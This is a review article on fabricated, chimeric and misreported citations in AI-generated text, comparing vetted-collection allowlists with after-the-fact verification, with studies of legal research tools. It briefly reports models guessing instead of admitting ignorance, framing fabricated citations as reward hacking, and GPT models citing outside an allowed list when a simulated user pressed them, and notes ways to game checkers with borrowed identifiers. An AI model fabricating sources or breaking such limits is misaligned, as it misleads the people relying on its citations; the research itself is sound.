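# Closed allowlists and open verification as safeguards against fabricated sources in AI-generated text

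## What fabricated sources are and the two ways to stop them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite court cases, scientific papers and quotations that do not exist. The best-known example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a US federal appeals court. Two New York lawyers cited it in a passenger's injury suit against the airline Avianca. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel found that ChatGPT had made the case up and sanctioned the lawyers.

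Institutions have two broad options for keeping such citations out. A closed allowlist lets a system cite only works in a vetted collection or from approved sites. Open verification lets the system cite anything and checks each citation after the text is written. How well either works depends a good deal on what is wrong with the citation.

### Four kinds of error

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, whether a person or an AI invented it. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated references from papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One reference credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in a real engineering journal, but the journal never published the article and the link is fake.

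A chimeric reference is a fabricated reference that mixes parts of a real work with invented authors, title or venue. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and got back "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The paper doesn't exist, but some of its author names, the start of its title and its journal name come from separate real publications. *Varghese* is also chimeric, because its docket number belongs to one real case and its page in the printed law reports belongs to another.

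AI-generated text can also misrepresent real sources, as the fake *Varghese* opinion does. It contains a false quotation, attributing words about the purpose of an air-travel treaty to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a genuine Supreme Court decision in which they do not appear. It also contains an unsupported citation, which is a real source cited for something it does not say. The opinion cites *In re Rimstat* for a point about bankruptcy, but that genuine decision concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue.

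Lawyers use nearly the same division. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court opinions as fictional citations, fictional case names on real but unrelated citations, fictional quotes, or fictional holdings.

A lookup will usually expose a wholly invented reference because it finds no matching record. Chimeras need more care. Another reference in Ansari's set has a valid identifier from the preprint server arXiv, but it leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicks the link and sees a paper may well stop there, so the lookup has to compare title, authors and venue one by one. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, treats an identifier that belongs to another work as an error in its own right.

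A catalog record won't reveal a false quotation or a citation that doesn't support its claim. A person or a program has to check a quotation by searching the source's text for the words. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement, because someone has to read the relevant passage and judge it.

Some false citations are hard to classify as either invention or sloppiness. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) tried to trace 423 false citations to the works behind them. They found a single identifiable work for 252, and in 185 of those only the authors were wrong. An error of this kind can be a chimera, which puts invented authors on a real title, or just a missing co-author, which looks more like a slip that people made long before chatbots.

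Researchers define fabricated references differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing-education literature, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no valid record and the entry contains provably false details. Missing authors or a missing venue do not count. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses a much looser definition. It sorts unverified references by how closely they resemble an indexed work, and 58.3% of those it counts as hallucinated are labeled "probable real", meaning they are likely genuine papers that narrowly missed the cutoff for a match. Only 6.0% resemble nothing in the index.

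Ansari started with 100 references that human checkers had already confirmed as false and classified 66 of them as "total fabrication". Probably fewer than 66 were entirely invented, because some use a real paper's identifier. Comparing fabrication rates across studies therefore requires checking how each study defines fabrication.

### Why a model writing from memory invents references

A model can imitate the format of a reference more easily than it can get the details right. Its training text contains an enormous number of references in almost the same format, but the details of any one paper may appear there only a handful of times.

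Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the pile. The authors prove that the model's rate of false statements when it writes is tied to its error rate at sorting:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

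Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both tend to be small for the facts that matter here. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones, and an author list presumably has far more wrong versions than that. A person's name doesn't help predict their birthday, so the model can't sort the right date from the wrong ones unless the training text supplied it. The result implies that, for arbitrary facts like these, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should err at least as often as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

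A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing improves a model's expected score. In May 2025, they asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

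Models fabricate more about a subject the less often it appears in their training data. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built around concepts that do not exist, describes this as well established. Two studies examine it in more detail for references.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer-science topics, and checked each field against OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. Every model got author names wrong most often, generally followed by venue, then title and year. When a prompt asked for fifteen references, the models got the author names right in 3% to 13% of cases and the title right in 11% to 40%. Accuracy fell when prompts asked for more references. For example, one model's titles were right 55% of the time in batches of five and 34% in batches of fifteen. Citation style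 made no measurable difference. Tong and colleagues likewise found that wrong author names were by far the most common fault in references based on real works.

Niimi's study is much smaller, at 100 references from GPT-4.1, but it shows that the model cited highly cited papers more accurately. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journal names, which stayed unreliable until a paper had about a thousand citations.

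Publication year showed no relation to fame, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as its sample year. Niimi compares four of the faulty records with the correct entries. All four faulty records are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

Models sometimes get even famous papers wrong. One faulty record, for a paper with more than 19,000 citations, has the right authors but a title that includes wording typical of a survey article. Niimi attributes this to interference between several well-known papers with similar titles. Models can also repeat someone else's error. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS fabrications, word for word, in an early version of an unrelated paper, and suspects that a model picked it up from there.

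Neither experiment let the models search or used the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact rates will not carry over. But models working from memory will probably still be less reliable on obscure papers, where readers most need a correct reference, than on widely cited ones.

### Closed allowlists

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to keep a model from relying on memory. The system fetches documents from a collection and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. If somebody has vetted the collection, the model at least starts from genuine sources. With retrieval alone, though, the model can still add a reference from memory or misread a document, and UNC Law Library notes that legal research tools built this way still hallucinate.

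A stricter version allows citations only to the retrieved documents. *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, takes this approach. The developer supplies the documents, and the software extracts each cited passage from them, so the model does not have to retype it. Anthropic describes the resulting citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents" and says the feature will not return a citation to anything outside them. This guarantee does not cover the quality of the documents, so the feature can still return a valid pointer to a forged paper if the developer supplies one.

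The loosest kind of allowlist approves websites instead of individual works. With OpenAI's *Web search* tool, a developer can restrict a model to up to 100 domains. OpenAI's sample list for a medical question consists of PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. Anthropic offers a similar filter. Both companies also let developers block particular domains, but a blocklist leaves the rest of the web open. Approving a domain lets the model use anything hosted there, including pages that the person who wrote the list has never seen.

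### Open verification

Open verification lets the system or the human author cite anything, and the references are checked afterwards. Looking up an identifier takes the least work. Many publications have a DOI, a permanent identifier, which a checker can look up in a registry such as Crossref to compare the record with the reference. If there is no identifier, the checker can search a bibliographic index for the title and compare the closest match's authors, venue and year with those in the reference.

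Both methods depend on what the index contains. Reports, software and web pages often have no entry, and a paper may be too new to have one, so a web search is the natural next step. Chen and colleagues added a web check to their study because a work missing from OpenAlex may not be in the index yet.

Human reading takes the most labor of any form of verification. Tong and colleagues report that NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. A person can judge odd cases that a matching rule can't handle, and can also catch false quotations and unsupported citations by opening the source instead of only confirming that it exists.

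### Two decisions, not one

When to check a source and what to check it against are separate choices, so both allowlists and open verification can be used either before or after the text is written.

| | Fixed collection | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| While the system writes | Retrieval from a vetted library; citations only to supplied documents; search of approved domains | Search of the whole web, with citations to whatever pages the system opens |
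| After the system has written | Lookup in one index, with rejection of anything absent | Lookup in several indexes, then web search, then a human reader |

People tend to mislabel the bottom left corner. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) presents a tool that compares finished references with a single index, Semantic Scholar, and marks each one as verified, partial or likely hallucinated. The index covers more than 200 million papers, and the tool seems reasonable as an early warning. But if an editor rejected every reference marked likely hallucinated, a genuine government report that Semantic Scholar does not list would be unusable, just as if it were missing from a vetted library. A check that accepts only what one index contains is an allowlist, even if the index is very large and the check happens after the work is finished.

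### Coverage, false alarms and gaming

Coverage, one of three measures for comparing the safeguards, is the share of genuine, relevant works that a collection or index contains. Gaps do harm in both systems, but they are harder to notice with an allowlist, because the system cannot cite a missing work and the reader will probably never learn that a better source existed. A checker flags a genuine work that its index lacks, which gives somebody a chance to correct the mistake.

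That flag is a false alarm, meaning a genuine reference flagged as fabricated. Thin coverage is one of several causes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five current tools and found them useful for early warnings but hampered by limited databases, incomplete records, and errors in extracting references from documents. Different versions of the same paper also cause problems, since a preprint and the later journal article may differ in year and venue. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or, if nobody reviews it, leaves an honest author with the blame. Loosening the match would reduce false alarms but increase misses, which are fabricated references that the check accepts as genuine.

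Gaming is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on what people do once they know the rule. Someone who wants a false reference to pass can attach a working identifier from another paper, get a false record into an index, or publish on a domain already on the allowlist. The first can also happen without intent. The borrowed identifiers in Ansari's collection look like ordinary language model output, and they would pass any checker that only tests whether the link works.

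## What each safeguard can catch in principle, and the arithmetic of false alarms

A closed allowlist prevents invented references only if the system cannot write a citation from outside the list. Telling a model to stay within the list is a weaker safeguard, though it worked in one test. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 four real papers and asked for a literature review on six topics, with at least one citation for each topic. The papers did not cover two of the topics. With a free choice of sources, the model fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. When the prompt restricted it to the four papers and told it to mark any gaps, it fabricated none of its 60 citations and marked every gap.

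The models followed the rule less reliably in a further test, in which a simulated user insisted that the editor would not accept gaps. GPT-5.2 cited something outside the list on 2 of 24 unsupported topics, and the weaker GPT-4o mini did so on 26 of 36. Most of those citations were to real papers, but in these cases the list had failed to restrict what the models cited.

### What an allowlist can stop

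Software can enforce the restriction. In *GRAFT* (2026), a literature search system, a language model finds papers by writing their identifiers one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software sets to zero the probability of any token that cannot lead to an identifier in the collection, so the model can't invent a paper, though it can still pick an irrelevant one. Anthropic's citation feature controls only the cited passages, so a developer who wants a strict allowlist would also have to catch any reference the model writes in the surrounding prose.

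A model can produce a chimeric reference even after finding a real record, because it may change details while copying them. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, avoids this by having the model choose a paper from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, while software writes the database's record directly to a file. Szeider tested this three times on 104 deliberately vague citations and found no corrupted records, against 6.7% when the model used only web search. A model that searched DBLP but wrote the entries itself also corrupted none, although it left 36.5% incomplete. Direct export is the safer design because it doesn't depend on the model copying accurately.

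Preventing false quotations requires a separate mechanism. When the model opened a quotation in GopherCite, the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), the software allowed only words that continued a passage in the supplied documents. Quotations therefore had to be verbatim, though they could still mislead out of context.

None of this stops a citation that fails to support its claim. In about 16% of Szeider's cases, the direct export returned a perfect record of the wrong paper, usually because the request was ambiguous. Even the right paper may not support the claim. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a proposal for journals on digestive and liver disease, notes that a real and correctly described article may concern a different population or outcome, or support only a weaker conclusion.

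### What a check afterwards can catch

Open verification also misses misreported sources if it stops at the catalog record, as Spinellis concedes in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* while suggesting an automatic identifier check at submission. Such errors are common. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a manuscript-checking tool, cites a 2017 review by Mogull that combined 15 studies and estimated that 14.5% of the citations examined misreported the source. Most of these errors were serious, meaning that the source did not support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The review appeared years before ChatGPT, so people were already making many unsupported citations without AI.

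Chimeras can get past a record lookup too. *Hallucination Detector* missed six fabrications in its own test, all with titles that matched a real paper's almost perfectly. In two, the listed authors largely matched as well. In the other four, the authors matched poorly or the software failed to extract them, so the title was most or all of the evidence for a match.

| Error | Closed allowlist enforced by software | Record lookup after writing | Opening the source after writing |
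|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented reference | Stops it, if the collection contains no fakes | Usually catches it, because no record matches | Catches it, because there is nothing to open |
| Chimeric reference | Stops it if software copies the whole record | Catches it only by comparing every field | Catches it if the reader compares the details |
| False quotation | Stops it only if software also copies the quotation | Cannot catch it | Catches it with a search of the full text |
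| Unsupported citation | Cannot stop it | Cannot catch it | Catches it if the reader judges the passage correctly |

### What happens when there is no record

No collection is complete. While building a set of correct records for its tests, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) got no result for 9.5% of lookups. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of several large collections of papers, matched 95.1% of references to an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Hand checks showed that most unmatched genuine references were to non-academic sources or had titles that the software had misread.

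An allowlist can wrongly exclude a genuine work, just as a checker can raise a false alarm by treating "not found" as "fabricated". Missing records can make the checker mistake a genuine work for a fake, but not the reverse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a language model with web search to judge citations. The search deteriorated partway through the study and the model began failing to confirm real works, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

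When a checker searches several indexes, its false alarm rate depends on how it combines the results. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers, looked up the same references by title in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging a reference when at least one of the three lacked it produced false alarms on 72.9% of genuine references. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut that to 4.9%, but the share of fabrications caught fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a chimera with a real title passes if any index lists that title. They recommend combining the stricter rule with a search for details that contradict the record. They also warn that a checker may mistake a failed connection for an empty result, so an author could be wrongly accused because a database was down.

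Some checkers have a third verdict for cases they cannot settle. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, call it "potential" and use it for variant author names and for sources such as blog posts and software repositories. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) likewise recommends manual review, not automatic rejection, for any reference that fails a check. This is fairer to authors, but someone still has to find out whether the source exists. Leaving entries undecided can also make a tool look better than it is. Kim and colleagues' checker left about 14% of entries undecided, and counting those as flags would raise its false-alarm rate from 5.1% to 14%.

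### Flag precision

How often a flag is right depends on three numbers: the base rate, the detection rate (the share of fabricated references that the checker flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine references that it flags). Bayes' theorem gives the formula:

flag precision = (base rate × detection rate) / [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker screens 10,000 references, catching 95% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. A fabrication rate of 0.2% is roughly the 2025 estimate that Badalova and Mayr cite for bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. A rate of 20% is closer to raw model output, since 17 of the 100 references in Niimi's GPT-4.1 experiment matched no real paper.

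| Illustrative figures for 10,000 references | Base rate 0.2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 20 | 2,000 |
| Genuine references | 9,980 | 8,000 |
| Fabricated references flagged | 19 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 499 | 400 |
| Flag precision | 3.7% | 83% |
| Misses | 1 | 100 |

Both columns use the same checker, which is 19 times as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one. When genuine references outnumber fabricated ones by 499 to 1, most of its flags are still false alarms. With these error rates, half the flags are correct only once 5% of references are fabricated.

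A higher detection rate would barely help with published papers. If the checker caught all 20 fabrications, its precision would rise from 3.7% to 3.9%. To make half its flags correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.19%. Axelsson likewise concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

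Real checkers show the same pattern. Using error rates from their benchmark, Kim and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right 2.9% of the time at a base rate of 0.5% and 59.5% of the time at a base rate of 20%. Their ranking of checkers hardly changes with the base rate because it depends on the ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate. So a benchmark can help an editor choose between tools, but the editor needs a local base rate to know whether even the best one is usable.

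The problem looks worse to an author. The illustrative checker would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms on an honest paper with 50 references. If the errors were independent, about 92% of such papers would have at least one, so a conference that automatically rejected every flagged paper would reject nearly all of them.

So the same tool is much better suited to raw model output than to published papers. Even with high precision, though, it misses some fabrications. At the 20% base rate, 100 of the 7,700 references that the checker accepted are fabricated. That is 1.3%, more than six times the rate among the published references before checking.

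### The cost of a second stage

Low precision is tolerable if a person checks every flag before anyone acts on it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, gives a rule for this check. A reference counts as fabricated if no corresponding paper can be found, or if the closest one differs in at least two key details, such as title and authors, and no reliable source confirms the reference's version of them.

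Suppose that a lookup takes five minutes, which is again only an illustration, and that the person always gets the answer right.

| Illustrative hours of hand-checking | Base rate 0.2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged references only | 43 (518 flags) | 192 (2,300 flags) |
| All 10,000 references | 833 | 833 |
| Extra hours per additional fabrication found by checking everything | 790 | 6.4 |

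The automatic stage adds very little to this. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) reports that its software checked 100 long conference papers in about 12 minutes. At 50 references a paper, 10,000 references would take around 24 minutes.

For published papers, two-stage checking is clearly better because it finds 19 of the 20 fabrications with about a twentieth of the labor. Checking everything would take another 790 hours to find the last one. For raw model output, the extra checking finds about one fabrication every six and a half hours, which might be justified for a court filing or a medical guideline.

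The estimate of 43 hours is probably too low. Flagged references include a disproportionate number of obscure reports and garbled titles, which take longer to trace than an ordinary journal article. At 15 minutes each, the 518 flags would take about 130 hours, still far less than 833 hours.

Reviewer fatigue is harder to quantify. At the lower base rate, a reviewer would clear about 26 genuine references for every fabricated one, and the calculation assumes that they examine the last as carefully as the first. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, and here 96% would be false.

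### The same sum for an allowlist

Now suppose the writer uses an allowlist that covers 95% of the genuine sources they need, and software enforces it completely. In the batch with a base rate of 0.2%, the allowlist blocks all 20 fabricated references and excludes 499 of the 9,980 genuine ones. This equals the number of false alarms from open verification, because both safeguards fail on 5% of genuine works. At a base rate of 20%, the allowlist blocks 2,000 fabrications and excludes 400 genuine sources. An allowlist therefore also makes more sense for raw model output than for careful human authors, for whom it would exclude about 25 genuine sources for each fabrication it prevented.

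After 43 hours of review, open verification restores all 499 works but lets one fabricated reference through. The allowlist lets no fabricated references through and needs no review of individual citations, but somebody had to vet the collection, and the 499 works stay out until somebody adds them.

If the system marks its gaps, as GPT-5.2 did for Jha and colleagues, a librarian could look for the missing works. At five minutes each, that would take about 42 hours, almost the same as reviewing the flags. It would probably take longer, because a gap marker describes the missing evidence without naming a work to look up. If the system does not mark its gaps, it may cite the nearest work on the list instead. The reader then gets a genuine source that doesn't quite support the claim, and neither the allowlist nor a record lookup will detect the problem.

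## Experiments on AI systems limited to vetted collections

In principle, an allowlist should stop a system from inventing sources but do little to stop it from misreading real ones. Much of the experimental evidence comes from legal research tools, which answer from a publisher's own database. A useful baseline for those results is how often models invent references when they have no collection to search.

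### Citing from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the engineer M. Z. Naser asked ten models for important papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI. None of the models could search. Software checked the 69,557 citations they produced against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

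The matching rule was strict, and counting near matches as real lowers the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Under the strict rule, 26.6% of citations in AI had no confirmed match, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature requires a subscription and probably appears less often in training data.

Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for its successor. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o mini, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out uncertain references.

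These rates probably understate how often the models invented references from memory. The fabrication rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for foundational papers, but only 41.7% for all 69,557 citations. Because the overall rate is lower than both, the total must include other citations. These most likely came from a second task, described in the study's appendix, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list and had little opportunity to invent any. The number of responses is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the strict fabrication rate for citing from memory is between 55% and 74%. The supplied list was also a small closed allowlist, so separate results for that task would have been useful, but the study does not report them.

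In a control condition, the prompt told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. The study also concludes from this that models fabricate references only when someone requests them, but the result mostly shows that the models can follow an instruction.

Most of the ten models were small or mid-sized, and the study left out reasoning models and the largest systems. The results are therefore a baseline for cheap chatbots without search but a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

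Models answering legal questions from memory have also done badly. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a law librarian's review, describes a test of 2023 models on more than 800,000 legal questions. GPT-4 gave false answers to 58%, GPT-3.5 to 69% and Meta's Llama 2 to 88%. In another study in the review, three 2024 chatbots answered the same legal scenarios with only the location changed. The error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

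### Legal research tools built on closed databases

Legal publishers seemed well placed to do better because they owned large, carefully edited collections of law. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its AI product, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval had reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. Neither company published evidence for these claims.

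In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three AI products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI could draw on LexisNexis's whole library of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched a similar range of primary law. Ask Practical Law AI used only Thomson Reuters's practice guides, more than 90,000 documents that the company's own lawyers write and maintain. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4 without any database and told it not to hedge.

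The researchers assembled 202 questions, taking 40 word for word from existing sets and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the test so they could not later pick ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

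An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority for its main points. Legally trained readers graded every answer by hand. Another reader regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them.

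| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three products. The products look worse in the last column, which is calculated from the rounded figures in the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall error rate largely because it answered so few questions. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or unsupported. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

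Westlaw's error rate partly reflects the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single error was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. The researchers also chose difficult questions, to test the publishers' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and they warn that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use.

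### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

The range of 17% to 33% covers both invented and misdescribed sources, which Magesh and colleagues do not report separately, though many people quote it as a measure of fake cases. They describe 20 errors in detail: ten from Westlaw, six from Lexis+ AI and four from Ask Practical Law AI. None involves a made-up case. The closest is a nonexistent paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to a real bankruptcy rule. Because these examples were chosen as illustrations, they don't give a rate, but they suggest that most of the errors concerned real law.

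Some of these errors were serious. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. It also wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it. A record lookup would not catch any of these errors.

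The causes of error differed between products. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI had failed to retrieve the best available documents in 47% of its errors. Westlaw's model had reasoned badly in 61% of its errors, often after retrieving relevant documents. An error could have more than one cause. Better search might have fixed many of the Lexis+ AI errors, but a larger or cleaner collection would have done little for most of Westlaw's.

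Filtering citations can even make an error harder to find. Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag, and its AI tool seemed to avoid citing them. But in several answers, it repeated a point from an overruled case without naming the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the statement first and added citations afterwards, leaving out the flagged ones. If so, the filter left the false claim in place and removed the citation that would have helped a reader check it.

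The researchers and the publishers disagree partly about what counts as a hallucination. After the test, LexisNexis released a second version of its product and said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this reading, the company was promising only that its links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could then cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question without breaking the promise. They had asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it responded with a real case by a different judge.

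Both points are fair. The narrower promise matters because a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case faces different trouble from one who misreads a real case. But it may not have held completely, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company provided access only after that version appeared, and the Westlaw test therefore came a month later than the others.

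The products had changed by the time the study appeared in its final form in a law journal in 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason, but also notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product.

### Specialist tools against a chatbot with web search

Magesh and colleagues compared tools limited to closed databases with a model that couldn't look anything up. Few lawyers now face that choice, because the popular chatbots search the web. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, made a more useful comparison in *VLAIR* (2025). It tested three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, against ChatGPT with web search, using answers collected in July 2025.

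Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers and the sources they expected. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for citing relevant and valid sources, and 10% for presentation. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI.

The closed databases made no visible difference to accuracy. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, and the specialist tools scored between 78% and 81%. ChatGPT was more accurate than the specialist average on five of the ten question types. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

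The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that required the most recent information. Vals AI attributes this to ChatGPT's web search, since legal tools often search only their own databases to keep their citations reliable.

A six-point lead is useful, but it is weak evidence about fabrication. The graders awarded up to three points for sources and could deduct points for citing a lower court when a higher one had ruled, omitting a citation or citing something irrelevant. Citing a nonexistent case would also have lost points, but the report has no separate count of such cases. ChatGPT and the specialist tools may both have invented few cases, and most of the gap may reflect the quality of the real sources they cited.

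The test may also have been easier than real research. Each question came with an instruction about where to look, such as "Search federal case law", so the tools did not have to identify the relevant jurisdiction, and nobody asked follow-up questions.

Another problem is that all the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Companies are more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores for specialist tools may be too high to represent the whole industry. Readers also can't tell from these scores whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved since 2024.

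LexisNexis had already withdrawn from an earlier Vals study of other legal tasks. The company said a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That may well be true, but the same reasoning could apply to almost any test of a product that changes every few months. Buyers then have to rely on the vendor's own account or on tests of older versions.

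The evidence about newer systems that search the open web is weaker. IntuitionLabs summarizes an audit of deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. In the leading systems, more than 94% of links were valid and more than 80% of sources were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the claims checked against the cited sources were accurate. The summary is second-hand, and a working link does not guarantee a genuine source, but the results resemble the pattern in the legal tools. Search alone, with or without an allowlist, seems to eliminate most nonexistent sources but leave many citations that don't support the claims attached to them.

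### Law students with a retrieval tool

The tests so far graded what the software produced. A person usually handles that output before it reaches a court or a client, and may catch some errors and add others. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured the finished work. Law students completed six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, including a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint. For each task, students were randomly assigned to use Vincent AI (a retrieval tool built on the legal publisher vLex's database), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI.

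LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covered the working paper, reports that the study included 127 students and found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports four in work done without AI. These counts include hallucinations of any kind, such as made-up facts, so the number of invented cases may be lower.

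vLex announced that its product hallucinated "even less than human researchers", in a press release titled *Ready for Primetime* (2025). A difference between three and four is far too small to support this. The published abstract says only that Vincent AI avoided adding hallucinations, which is a more reasonable reading.

The gap between three and 11 is more interesting but could still be due to chance. If the two groups completed the same number of assignments and each error was independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The errors may not have been independent, since one careless student could have made several of them.

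Even if the difference is real, retrieval may not explain all of it. The two tools ran on different models, and Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts. It is also unclear how much the students checked before handing in their work. The trial is better evidence of which product a law firm might prefer than of the effect of a closed collection.

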